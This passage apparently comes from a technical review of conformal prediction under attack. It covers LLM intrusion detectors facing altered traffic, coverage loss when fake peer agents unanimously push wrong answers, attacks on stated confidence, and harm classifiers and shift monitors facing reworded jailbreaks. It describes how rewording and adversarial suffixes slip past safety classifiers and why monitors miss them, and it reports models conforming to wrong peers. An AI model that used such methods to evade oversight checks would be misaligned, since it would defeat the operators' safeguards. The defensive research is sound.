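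Li also tried a standard remedy for drifting data, which gives more weight to the clean calibration cases that resemble the test traffic. On CIC-IDS-2018, coverage stayed at about 39%. On RT-IoT2022, with larger changes, it was 16%, 73% or 64% depending on the random sample. The altered traffic was so different from clean traffic that a few calibration cases received most of the weight.

Calibration on random changes assumes that the attacker also picks changes at random. Li tested an attacker who tries 20 changes, queries the model after each one and keeps the change that makes the true label least likely. On CIC-IDS-2018, this lowered coverage to about 87.5% for LLaMA3-8B and to between 76.0% and 78.8% for Qwen3-8B, even though the threshold had been calibrated on altered traffic. When the attacker instead used a different model to choose among 20 changes, the target still misclassified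 66% to 72% of the connections it had originally classified correctly, but coverage stayed close to 95%. How often an attack changes labels is therefore a poor guide to how much it lowers conformal coverage.

### Scoring only what the attacker cannot change

To stop the attacker who queries the model, Li removes every feature the attacker can affect. Let O(x) be the set containing the original connection x and every altered version the attacker can produce. Let φ(x) be the features that the model actually reads. If φ(x′) = φ(x) for every x′ in O(x), then

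s(φ(x′), y) = s(φ(x), y) for every label y

The altered connection gets the same scores as the original, and therefore the same prediction set at any threshold. Coverage under attack therefore equals coverage on clean traffic, which is at least 1 − α by the ordinary conformal theorem. This holds even if the attacker knows the model, the threshold, the calibration data and the true label, as long as every possible change leaves the model's input the same. With smoothing and verification, the scores can still change, and these methods calculate by how much, which is why they need a higher threshold.

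Deleting only the features that the attacker sets directly isn't enough. An attacker who controls the number of packets also controls the packet rate, which is the number of packets divided by the duration. For each connection in a sample, Li makes eight random changes to the features the attacker sets, recalculates all the others and deletes any that change. On RT-IoT2022, this left the connection's duration and four features of the reply traffic, such as the number of packets sent back.

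The table compares the versions on RT-IoT2022 under the attack with 20 queries.

| Features used | Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Coverage, clean | Coverage, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Qwen3-8B | 99.4% | 6.2% | 96.4% | 0.1% |
| Without directly controlled features | LLaMA3-8B | 94.2% | 93.2% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| Without dependent features either | Qwen3-8B | 91.3% | 91.3% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

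The attack removed the true label from nearly every prediction set with all features, but changed nothing with only the invariant features in any of nine runs across three language models. Sets built from only the invariant features averaged between 1.10 and 1.44 labels, compared with slightly under one with all features on clean traffic, where some sets were empty. Restricting the features also lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 14 points.

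LLaMA3-8B's accuracy was 99.4% with all features, 94.2% without the directly controlled ones and 85.7% with only the invariant ones, so most of the loss comes from removing the dependent features. An operator might keep the dependent features and accept slightly lower coverage, but the measured coverage loss of 0.5 to 1.0 points applies only to an attacker who tries 20 random changes. A more thorough search could lower coverage further, but it would not affect the invariant version.

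The exact guarantee holds only if O(x) describes what real attackers can do. In Li's experiment, the simulated attack never alters the five remaining features. Finding them unchanged therefore confirms that the deletion procedure worked, but doesn't show that a real attacker couldn't affect them. A real attacker can lengthen a connection by waiting before closing it, and can often get more reply packets by sending more requests. If the attacker can do either, the features aren't invariant and the theorem doesn't apply. The eight random changes could also miss a dependency that appears only under unusual conditions.

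An attacker can also choose a type of intrusion that the system handles badly, without altering any features. With calibration on altered traffic, average coverage was close to 95%, but coverage for the worst class was 48% on HIKARI-2021 and 60% on CIC-IDS-2018. Calibrating a separate threshold for each label raised worst-class coverage to 98% and 94%, respectively. The prediction sets became noticeably larger on HIKARI-2021 but hardly changed on CIC-IDS-2018, where they already contained most of the labels.

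## Language models calibrated alone and tested among wrong peers

Li's strongest defence against altered network traffic works because the model reads only features that the attacker cannot change. Language models in a multi-agent debate, however, answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. An attacker who controls some of these answers can change a model's confidence without altering the question.

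In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated conformal prediction on language models that answered alone, then tested the models after showing them other agents that all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) had already described the behaviour behind this result, in which language models abandon correct answers in favour of a majority, even on simple problems.

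### Asking the same question twice

The main experiments used four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. An answer's nonconformity score was 1 minus the probability the model assigned to it.

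1. Ask each model every question on its own and record the probability of each option.
2. Set the threshold from the scores of the correct answers on a random half of the data, with a target of 90%.
3. Ask the questions again, this time with six short invented messages in which other agents say which option they would choose.
4. On the other half of the data, check whether the correct answer still passes the threshold from step 2.

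Hu and Su averaged the results over 2,000 random splits and repeated the experiment three times with different messages. When all six agents chose the same wrong option, coverage was 73.9%. It was about 94% both when the agents disagreed and when they all chose the correct option. Giving one agent a title such as "committee chair" made almost no difference.

Since coverage rose with the other two kinds of messages, the fall probably doesn't come from asking twice or from a longer prompt. This needs checking because a model may change its answer just because it is asked again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five copies of GPT-4o to reconsider questions on which they had disagreed. The copies changed 37% of their answers without seeing any other answer. Where a copy had kept its answer, it switched to a peer's in 29.3% of cases after seeing the others'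 choices. Some of these switches corrected an error. Counting every changed answer as conformity would therefore exaggerate both the influence of peers and its harm. Hu and Su avoid this problem by measuring coverage, but they didn't test the models answering again without any messages.

### Answers pushed out and pulled in

Let s₀ be the correct answer's nonconformity score when the model answers alone, s₁ its score after the messages, and q the threshold. The loss of coverage is

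P(s₀ ≤ q) − P(s₁ ≤ q) = P(s₀ ≤ q < s₁) − P(s₁ ≤ q < s₀)

The first term on the right is the share of cases in which the messages remove the correct answer from the prediction set, and the second is the share in which they add it. Cases that stay on the same side of the threshold cancel out.

In the first of the three runs, messages from wrong peers lowered coverage by 16.6 points, from 90.1% to 73.5%. The prediction sets lost the correct answer in 19.8% of cases and gained it in 3.2%.

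Wrong peers can help when a model on its own strongly prefers one wrong option and the peers choose a different wrong option. Their messages weaken the model's preference, and some of the probability can move to the correct answer. Correct peers also sometimes do harm. When all six peers chose the correct option, their messages removed it from the prediction set in 3.9% of cases and added it in 7.3%, a net gain of 3.4 points.

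The equation shows that coverage depends on whether scores cross the threshold, not on how much they change. An answer far inside the threshold can lose a lot of probability and stay in the set, while one barely inside it drops out after a small loss. The equation only tallies these crossings and can't predict how a model will respond to its peers.

### The questions that lose the most coverage

Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities and treated the result as a single predictor. The table groups the questions by the probability this predictor assigned to the correct answer before any messages, from lowest to highest.

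| Questions, by probability of the correct answer | Coverage alone | Coverage among wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| Next 10% | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| Next 20% | 100% | 70.7% |
| Next 30% | 100% | 84.3% |
| Highest 30% | 100% | 97.3% |
| All questions | 90.1% | 75.7% |

With a 90% target, the threshold falls near the boundary between the first two rows. Coverage in the first row was already poor, as a marginal guarantee allows. Coverage fell from 87% to 47% in the second row, which contains the low-confidence questions that the prediction sets had still mostly covered.

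These percentages are imprecise because the samples are small. The run produced 1,200 pairs of model and question across four models, so the combined predictor had 300 questions, and only about 30 of them belong to the second row. Coverage in that row had a standard deviation of about 20 points across splits, both with and without messages. The direction of the effect is still clear, because each of the four models also lost between 10 and 51 points of coverage on its own version of this group.

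The 14-point fall in overall coverage, to 76%, should alarm anyone who has correct answers to compare with. Hu and Su describe the 76% as reassuring to an operator who monitors only the average, which seems too generous. An attack on fewer questions would be much harder to notice, since overall coverage fell no lower than 86% when wrong peers appeared on only a tenth of the questions.

Averaging the models gave little protection because all four read the same messages, which pushed their probabilities in the same direction. In the second row, the combined predictor had lower coverage than three of its four members.

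### Why reweighting changes nothing

The standard remedy for drifting data gives each calibration case x a weight

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_cal(x)

where the two terms are the probabilities of seeing x in testing and in calibration. If hard questions are twice as common in testing, they count twice in calibration. This remedy already failed on Li's altered traffic. Here it fails because the questions are the same in calibration and testing, so every weight is 1 and the threshold stays where it was. Even an operator who knew in advance which questions would come with wrong peers could not express this in weights that depend only on the question.

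Even if an operator counts the peers' messages as part of the input, there are no calibration cases with messages to give more weight to, because the models answered alone during calibration. If the operator collected such cases, the attacker could still write different messages. Hu and Su therefore argue that reweighting is the wrong tool against an attacker who can change the messages after the operator has estimated the weights.

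### Calibrating each model separately

In the main experiment, the four models shared one threshold, which kept every option with a probability of at least 0.04%. It was this low because three of the models gave the correct answer a probability below 0.1% on 12% to 21% of questions, compared with 1.7% of questions for Llama. Llama seemed immune to the messages because calibrating it with the other models had loosened its threshold.

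| Model | Average probability of the correct answer, alone | Average fall among wrong peers | Coverage, shared threshold | Coverage, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.75 | 0.15 | 90.6% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 0.23 | 68.4% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.38 | 99.3% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 37.5% | 61% |

Separate thresholds help Qwen most and remove Llama's apparent immunity. They give a fairer picture of each model but don't reduce the total loss, since each coverage column averages about 74%.

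Separate calibration works better with a 95% target, giving coverage of about 90% for Qwen and 88% for Mistral. A higher target loosens the threshold, so the correct answer has to lose more probability before it is excluded from the prediction set. With a 99% target, coverage didn't fall, but the threshold was so loose that the prediction sets excluded almost nothing.

Gemma and Qwen were about equally confident on their own, but among wrong peers Qwen's probability for the correct answer fell five times as far. Operators therefore can't use a model's ordinary confidence to tell how vulnerable it is. Hu and Su suggest a stress test that counts how often each candidate model changes its answer when shown wrong peers. Across six models, those that changed their answers more often generally had lower coverage under pressure, with rank correlations of −0.89 and −0.71 on two sets of tasks, where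 −1 would be a perfect ranking. The correlations for average confidence were weaker, at −0.20 and +0.37. The test can help an operator choose between models, but six models are too few to establish how many changed answers would be safe.

### Calibrating among wrong peers

The remaining fix is to set the threshold using scores the models gave after reading wrong peers' responses, much as other methods calibrate on attacked images. Calibration conditions then match test conditions again, and the combined predictor's coverage returned to 90.0%. In the second row of the earlier table, coverage rose from 47.4% to 83.9%.

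The repair works by admitting more answers. For the combined predictor, it lowered the minimum probability for including an option from 10.3% to 0.9%. Suppose wrong peers reduce the correct answer's probability to 6%, raise their own answer's to 90%, and leave the other two options at 3% and 1%. The old threshold would return only the peers' answer, while the new one would return all four options. The average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 options.

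Larger prediction sets matter most in a system that acts when its set contains only one answer and otherwise asks a human. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposed this rule for debates between language models. When a system calibrated on solo answers follows this rule among peers that are wrong, it sometimes acts on their answer without asking a human.

With ordinary calibration and no messages, Hu and Su's combined predictor acted on 44.6% of questions. After calibration on pressured data, it acted on only 3.6% of questions among wrong peers, which is hardly enough to justify automation. Recalibration caused only part of this drop. Wrong peers had already reduced the share to 9.2% under the old threshold, because their messages often left the predictor split between several options.

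Hu and Su object that this repair needs labels showing which questions the attacker will target, and that an operator with such labels could simply drop those questions. The objection holds if the operator wants to keep the stricter threshold for ordinary questions. An operator who used the looser threshold for every question would need no labels, and coverage on ordinary questions could only rise. But the sets would be larger even when nobody attacks, and Hu and Su don't report how much larger.

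The operator would also have to guess what the attacker's messages look like. The messages in these experiments stated an opinion without giving reasons. In 487 of 5,200 cases in the study by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o kept its answer when it saw only its peers' answers but switched to a peer's answer when it also saw their reasoning. In 166 of those cases, it gave up a correct answer. A threshold calibrated on opinions alone could therefore be too strict for peers who give reasons.

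When Wang and colleagues tested their rule on later rounds of debate, they calculated a new threshold for each round, using debates in which the models had already read each other's messages rather than solo answers. With a target of 90%, coverage stayed between 87.6% and 93.2% across four rounds, eight subjects from one benchmark and two other benchmarks. The peers in those debates were ordinary models that behaved the same way in calibration and testing. Hu and Su's results therefore apply to an operator who leaves peers out of the calibration. An attacker who wrote the messages would break exchangeability in the debate system too, but these experiments don't measure how much coverage the system would lose.

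### How far the results extend

The largest model that Hu and Su tested, Qwen2.5-32B, was also the most confident on its own. Its coverage among wrong peers was 63.0% with its own threshold, so its size didn't protect it. But it belongs to the same family as the most vulnerable small model, and the results are weak evidence about models that are much larger or from other developers.

The loss extends beyond two benchmarks. Across six models and seven types of task, coverage among wrong peers was 69.8%. Coverage was lower than on the same benchmark without messages by about 12 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, 15 on TruthfulQA and 25 on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark of academic questions. All of these tasks are multiple-choice. In open-ended tasks, the operator would first have to produce a list of candidate answers, and wrong peers could affect that step too.

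Hu and Su always used six messages, so they can't say how many wrong peers an attacker needs. They also didn't run the attack in a deployed system. Their attacker has to control either the software that passes messages between models or an agent that can insert several false messages. A system that checks who sent each message might block the attack before it reached the model.

The main results depend on a single kind of score, the probability that a model assigns to each option. Hu and Su also tried a rule that builds sets from cumulative probabilities. Its coverage hardly fell, but it gave no real protection because its sets contained nearly all four options even without messages.

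### Confidence stated in words

Many commercial models don't expose their probabilities, so operators ask them to state a confidence with each answer, such as "B, 80%". Wang and colleagues use such stated probabilities. Hu and Su write that coverage collapsed with these scores too, but they give no figures because nobody could reproduce those runs from their released data.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, directly attacked the confidence that models state. Some attacks slightly reword a question while keeping its meaning close to the original. Others add words to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. The attacker needs to see only the model's replies. The questions came from medical, general-knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

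The table shows the results of one attack that replaces, swaps or removes words in the question. The first row averages the results for the two models that Obadinma and Zhu tested more extensively than the other two.

| Model | Average fall in stated confidence | Questions with lower confidence | Average fall on those questions | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 points | 42.5% | 17.6 points | 42.0% |
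| Llama-3-70B | 4.7 points | 32.5% | 13.2 points | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8 points | 37.9% | 11.1 points | 13.3% |

The average falls are modest because the models' confidence did not fall on more than half the questions. On the others, a fall of 11 to 18 points could easily push confidence below a threshold such as 80%. The models were most vulnerable when they had to state their confidence in each step of their reasoning, which also made them less confident before the attack.

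Adding words to the system prompt had less consistent effects. The most effective attack of this kind lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 29.5 points in one setting and by 10.3 points over all settings. For GPT-3.5, the same method lowered it by only 1.6 points, while random words about uncertainty lowered it by 0.8. Like false peers, an altered system prompt leaves the question unchanged, and it affects every question that follows.

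All these attacks try to lower confidence, so their main effect on a system with a threshold would be to send more correct answers to human reviewers. Obadinma and Zhu didn't test attacks that raise confidence. They expect such attacks to have less room to raise it, because the models already state high confidence most of the time. That limits how far average confidence can rise, but an attacker who wants the system to accept a wrong answer only has to raise its confidence from just below the threshold to just above it.

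An attacker may not need to raise the confidence of errors. Obadinma and Zhu also tested questions from a collection of adversarial text that earlier researchers had designed to cause wrong answers, without regard to confidence. These questions reduced accuracy, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%. In another test, Obadinma and Zhu removed words from the questions one at a time, starting with the most important. Answers changed more often as more words were removed, but average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even when most of the words were gone. A threshold on stated confidence would therefore let many of these wrong answers through.

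The defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried did not help much. Two of them alter the prompt before the model reads it, by paraphrasing it or randomly changing its characters. Both also changed the stated confidence on unattacked prompts. On one benchmark, paraphrasing raised Llama-3-8B's average confidence on these prompts by 24.8 points, so an operator using this defence would have to recalibrate the threshold. A third defence rejects prompts with improbable wording, but it missed most of the attacks written to sound natural.

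## Harm classifiers facing adversarially rewritten prompts

Operators often put a classifier in front of a language model to catch harmful requests. Users can reword a harmful request until the classifier passes it, much as loan applicants adapt to a bank's rule. Rewording changes the classifier's input, whereas the false messages from other agents did not change the question. Rewording also has no obvious distance measure for defining a perturbation ball. Most of the methods below therefore examine incoming requests as a group, then adjust the threshold, raise an alarm or abstain.

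Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, tested a classifier on WildGuardMix, a labelled collection of ordinary prompts and adversarial rewrites. The classifier, a small language model called DistilBERT, labels each prompt as "safe" or as one of 13 kinds of risk. They trained it on 10,719 ordinary prompts and no rewrites. On a separate test set, it correctly classified 78.5% of 834 ordinary prompts but only 59.1% of 793 rewritten ones. Some of the errors on rewritten prompts confused one kind of risk with another, rather than passing a risky prompt as safe.

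A conformal threshold set on ordinary prompts loses its guarantee on rewritten ones because the two kinds of prompt are not exchangeable. Skalse and colleagues compared two methods that adjust the threshold while the system is running.

### Adjusting the threshold after every request

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the older of the two methods, known as ACI. It keeps a working miss rate α(t) alongside the target α. For request t, the system returns every label whose nonconformity score is within the 1 − α(t) quantile of the calibration scores. It then learns the true label, sets error(t) to 1 if the prediction set missed it and 0 otherwise, and updates

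α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t))

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and makes the next set larger. A hit raises α(t) by 0.0005 and makes the next set smaller. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α(t) stays level only if the sets miss 10% of the time.

The proof of the long-run guarantee rests on the fact that α(t) cannot drift far. If it falls below 0, the system returns every label, so the next set cannot miss and α(t) rises. If it goes above 1, the system returns no labels, so the next set must miss and α(t) falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

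α(T+1) − α(1) = γ · Σ (α − error(t))

The left side is at most max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ in size. Dividing by γT gives

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

With γ = 0.005, α(1) = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the gap is at most 0.905/50, or 0.018. The sets therefore miss between 8.2% and 11.8% of the true labels. After only 1,000 rounds, the gap could be as large as 0.18.

This argument assumes nothing about the requests, so it holds even if an attacker chooses each one after seeing α(t). But it doesn't limit the size of the prediction sets. Suppose an attacker can always give the true label a higher score than any calibration case. Starting from α(t) = 0.1, the system misses the true label 23 times in a row before α(t) drops below 0 and the system returns all 14 labels. From then on, it returns every label for nine requests out of ten and misses the true label on the tenth. Coverage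 approaches 90%, but none of the sets are useful. An attacker could also submit 200 easy requests first. If the system covers the true label each time, α(t) rises from 0.1 to 0.2, which shrinks the set for the harmful request that follows.

ACI also needs the true label of every request to calculate error(t). For a harm classifier, that label comes from a human reviewer or a stronger model, and an operator who could have every request reviewed this way would have little need for the classifier.

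### Learning from one request in twenty

Skalse and colleagues' method, OCPQ (online conformal prediction with queries), requests few labels and receives no feedback on whether any set it returned was right. A label's nonconformity score is the classifier's highest probability minus that label's probability. The operator chooses a grid of possible thresholds m, from 0, which includes only the top label, to 1, which includes all labels. For each request, OCPQ does the following.

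1. With a small probability ε, it sends the request to a reviewer, returns no prediction set and learns the true label.
2. Otherwise, it picks a threshold at random, favouring those with high estimated rewards so far, and returns the corresponding prediction set.
3. After a query, it calculates the reward R that each threshold would have earned. This is 1 − m(1 − β) if the threshold's set would have contained the true label, and 0 if not.

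The operator chooses β, with higher values favouring coverage over small sets. Because OCPQ receives few labels, each one must represent many requests. OCPQ adds 1 to every threshold's total on a round without a query and 1 − (1 − R)/ε on a round with one, where R is the threshold's reward and ε is the probability of a query. If ε = 0.05 and R = 0.9, a query adds −1, and the average over all rounds is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, which equals R.

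The coverage guarantee follows from the reward. The threshold m = 1 always includes the true label and earns β on every round, so the best fixed threshold earns at least β on average. A round earns at most 1 if its set contains the true label and nothing otherwise, so coverage is at least as high as OCPQ's average reward. Coverage can therefore fall below β only by as much as OCPQ earns less than the best fixed threshold. With M thresholds and ε = T^(−1/3), Skalse and colleagues prove that this shortfall is on average at most

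(2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

OCPQ queried about 5.4% of the 6,404 rewritten prompts. The table shows the results for β = 0.75, with the guaranteed coverage calculated from the formula.

| Thresholds in the grid | Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 77.6% | 5.75 |
| 64 | 48% | 72.1% | 2.99 |

These figures count queried prompts as misses. Among the prompts for which OCPQ returned a set, coverage was about 82% with 8 thresholds and 76% with 64. The guarantee is much weaker than the measured result. With 64 thresholds, the operator would need about a million requests, about 10,000 of them queried, before the guarantee limited the possible shortfall to five points.

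ACI's coverage depends on the target the operator sets, and Skalse and colleagues ran it with targets from 65% to 95%. They compared it with OCPQ by plotting set size against coverage over a range of settings, because ACI's target and OCPQ's β mean different things. At similar coverage, ACI produced smaller sets, but Skalse and colleagues call the difference surprisingly small, given that ACI received every label and OCPQ received about one in twenty.

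OCPQ's guarantee assumes that the attacker fixes the sequence of requests in advance. The attacker may know the classifier and the algorithm, but cannot adapt a request to how the system handled earlier ones. A user who keeps rewording a blocked request until it passes violates this assumption. The experiment doesn't test such a user either, since it presents a fixed collection of prompts in random order.

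### One hundred harmful requests among ten thousand

Both methods control an average over all requests. An operator with 10,000 requests and a target miss rate of 10% accepts 1,000 misses. If only 100 of the requests are harmful, the prediction sets could miss the true label of all 100 and still meet the target. A rewording attack tends to produce this outcome because it concentrates the errors on harmful requests.

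The operator could run a separate copy of ACI for harmful requests, with its own α(t) that changes only when the true label is harmful. The same bound then applies, but T is only 100. With γ = 0.005, the bound allows a gap of 1.81, which is no limit because two rates can't differ by more than 1. With γ = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.1, so the sets would miss no more than 20 of the 100 harmful requests. However, the larger γ makes the threshold much less stable, since each miss now lowers α(t) by 0.09. The operator also needs a label for every request to know which ones are harmful. At OCPQ's query rate for 10,000 requests, reviewers would see only about five of the 100.

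### Detecting a shift in the classifier's scores

An operator without labels can check whether the classifier's scores have changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample from the start of the stream. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. The monitor raises an alarm when this gap exceeds a threshold that Leong set using 50 streams of harmless prompts.

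Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or published jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer). Leong tested four classifiers on five kinds of shift, in 800 runs. A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The monitor did this in 694 runs (86.8%). In the other 106, it raised a false alarm before the shift or on the matching stream.

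With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Across both window sizes, the average ranged from 23.5 prompts for a DeBERTa classifier on published jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard on prompts that mix languages. Harmful requests can get through during this delay.

These streams make detection easier than it would be in practice, because they change abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Leong points out that the monitor may be responding to the larger share of harmful prompts rather than to a loss of accuracy. In a simulation where shifted prompts made up a small, constant share of the traffic, the monitor detected them at least 80% of the time only when that share reached 20%. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, did so at 4%, after about 930 prompts. The 100 harmful requests in the earlier example make up only 1% of the traffic. More varied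 harmless traffic also raised the monitor's false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%, so the operator would have to recalibrate it on representative traffic.

Successful attacks can be the hardest to detect, because a harmful prompt that fools the classifier gets the same low score as a harmless one. Leong took 22 harmful prompts with added text that had made DeBERTa score them as safe. A monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. The same prompts raised Llama Guard's scores, and a monitor on those scores detected them in 14 of 40 runs. With only 22 prompts, this is a rough estimate of how much a second classifier would help.

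### Conformal coverage after the shift

Leong also tested whether reweighting the calibration cases could restore coverage after an alarm. The conformal layer chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" with a 90% coverage target, and abstains if its prediction set contains both labels or neither. The table gives coverage for two of the shifts, calculated from the reported losses and gains.

| Classifier | Before the shift | Paraphrases | Paraphrases, reweighted | Adversarial suffixes | Adversarial suffixes, reweighted |
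|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 90% | 90% |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 63% | 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 47% | 53% |

Much of the loss probably comes from the calibration data. Every calibration prompt was harmless and every prompt after the shift was harmful, so the threshold reflected only how well the label "safe" fits harmless prompts. The threshold would have given no guarantee for harmful prompts even if they had not been reworded.

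Leong estimated the weights by training a simple model to distinguish the calibration prompts from the new ones, using the classifier's internal representation of each prompt. These representations have 768 to 4,096 dimensions, and the model separated the two groups perfectly for every classifier except DeBERTa. In those cases, every calibration prompt looked completely unlike the new prompts and received the minimum weight. Because the weights were equal, the threshold barely changed. The weighting failed in the opposite way on Li's network traffic, where a few cases received most of the weight.

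Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions prevented the perfect separation. On published jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't repeat this test on the other shifts or measure how often the system abstained.

### Recognizing jailbreaks from a new source

Operators can calibrate on known jailbreak methods, but attackers keep inventing new ones. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a stream of attack prompts could have come from any source in the calibration data, where a source is one attack method used against one model. The test should not raise an alarm when the stream switches from one known source to another.

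Their detector, Persist-3, measures how far each prompt's internal representation in the attacked model lies from the centre of each known source. It turns this distance S_k into a conformal p-value for source k:

p_k = (1 + number of calibration prompts from source k with a distance of at least S_k) / (n_k + 1)

where n_k is the number of calibration prompts from that source. A small p-value is evidence that the prompt came from somewhere else. The detector then combines the evidence as follows.

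1. For each known source, average −log p_k over the last ten prompts.
2. Take the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the known source that fits best.
3. Raise an alarm if this smallest average stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Suppose there are two known sources and a stream comes from source 1, with typical p-values of 0.5 for source 1 and 0.01 for source 2. The average negative natural logs of the p-values are about 0.7 and 4.6, and the smaller one is too low to raise an alarm. A stream from a new source might have p-values of 0.02 and 0.01, making the smaller average 3.9. An ordinary test that rejects as soon as any known source fits badly would raise an alarm in both cases.

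Qian and colleagues tested 11 attack methods against four models, leaving one source at a time out of the calibration data. Each stream had 1,000 prompts, and those that switched source did so halfway. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches to an unseen source, while SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known source, and each did so on fewer than 1% of the streams that switched between known sources. An advantage of Persist-3 is that prompts from an old source stop affecting its decisions after 12 new ones.

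Both detectors miss new sources that resemble a known one, because the closest known source explains the prompts well enough. Across the 11 methods, the correlation between detection rate and distance from the nearest known source was 0.98, partly because Qian and colleagues measured distance with the same p-values that the detector uses. They also prove that the probability of detection approaches one as the window grows, but their bound can require a window much longer than ten prompts. With ten known sources, 99 calibration prompts for each and an average 1 above the threshold, the bound guarantees 90% detection only with a window of about 61 prompts.

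Qian and colleagues added the detectors to two existing prompt filters and replayed recorded attacks on one model. After an alarm, the system sends all later prompts to a stricter review.

| Filter | Successful attacks blocked by the filter alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The detectors sent an extra 8% to 16% of prompts to review. Every 100 extra reviews stopped five to eight attacks, assuming that review always prevents the harmful answer.

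The theory assumes that all prompts between two switches are independent draws from one source. An attacker can break this assumption by alternating between known and new methods, which makes detection less reliable. The streams also contain only attack prompts, so an operator would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic.

### Abstention with the whole test batch in view

Learning theory offers guarantees that hold even when test inputs don't resemble the training data. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) begins with a simple attack that defeats any selective classifier with a fixed confident region. The attacker finds one input that the system accepts and gets wrong, then submits it repeatedly. If the whole test batch is copies of this input, the selective risk is 100%, however rare the error was on ordinary data.

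Rejectron, a method for problems with two labels, looks at the whole unlabelled batch before deciding which inputs to answer. A thousand copies of one unusual input stand out even if a single copy looks normal.

1. Train a classifier h on n labelled examples from the ordinary distribution P.
2. Receive n test inputs, which an attacker may have chosen with full knowledge of h and the training data.
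3. Search for another classifier c of the same type that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs still accepted.
4. Reject every input on which c and h disagree, and repeat the search until there is no such c.

The true labelling rule f is a candidate for c, since it agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on many accepted test inputs, f would disagree with it on those inputs and the search would continue. So when the search ends, h can be wrong on only a few of the accepted inputs. Rejectron also rejects few ordinary inputs, because every c it uses agrees with h on the training examples.

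The theorem assumes that f belongs to a known class of rules and stays the same in testing. The second assumption suits rewritten prompts, since a reworded harmful request is still harmful. The bound depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every combination. For rules that label every input above some cut-off as harmful, d is 1. Different cut-offs can give a single input either label, but no cut-off labels the lower of two inputs harmful and the higher one safe.

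For test inputs drawn from any distribution Q, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with high probability

share of P rejected + share of Q answered wrongly ≤ ε

where ε is of order √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors. They prove a similar bound for the attacker in step 2, who picks the test inputs directly. With d = 10 and 100,000 examples, √(d/n) is 1%. If the test inputs came from P, the error would be of order d/n, or 0.01%. No method can avoid this difference for arbitrary Q, because Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(d/n).

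The error term is a share of all test inputs, so the theorem doesn't bound selective risk. In a batch of 10,000 with ε = 1%, the system could give up to 100 wrong answers. If it accepted only 200 inputs, half of its answers could be wrong. The theorem also doesn't limit how much of the attacker's batch the system rejects, so an attacker can still create a lot of work for reviewers.

Applying the theorem to a harm classifier is difficult. For a neural network with millions of parameters, d would probably be far larger than the number of labelled prompts, so the bound would be above 1. The guarantee also depends on the assumption about f. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of the inputs, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below the order of √η, which is 10% for η = 1%. A prompt filter must also respond before it has seen a whole batch. Goldwasser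 and colleagues suggest running the method afterwards, for example once a day, to flag earlier decisions for inspection.

### Injected inputs in a sequence

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a system that must decide on each input as it arrives. On every round, the attacker either injects an input of their choice or lets an ordinary one through, drawn from a fixed distribution. The system gives one of two labels or abstains, then learns the true label, but never learns which inputs the attacker injected. Its total error over T rounds is

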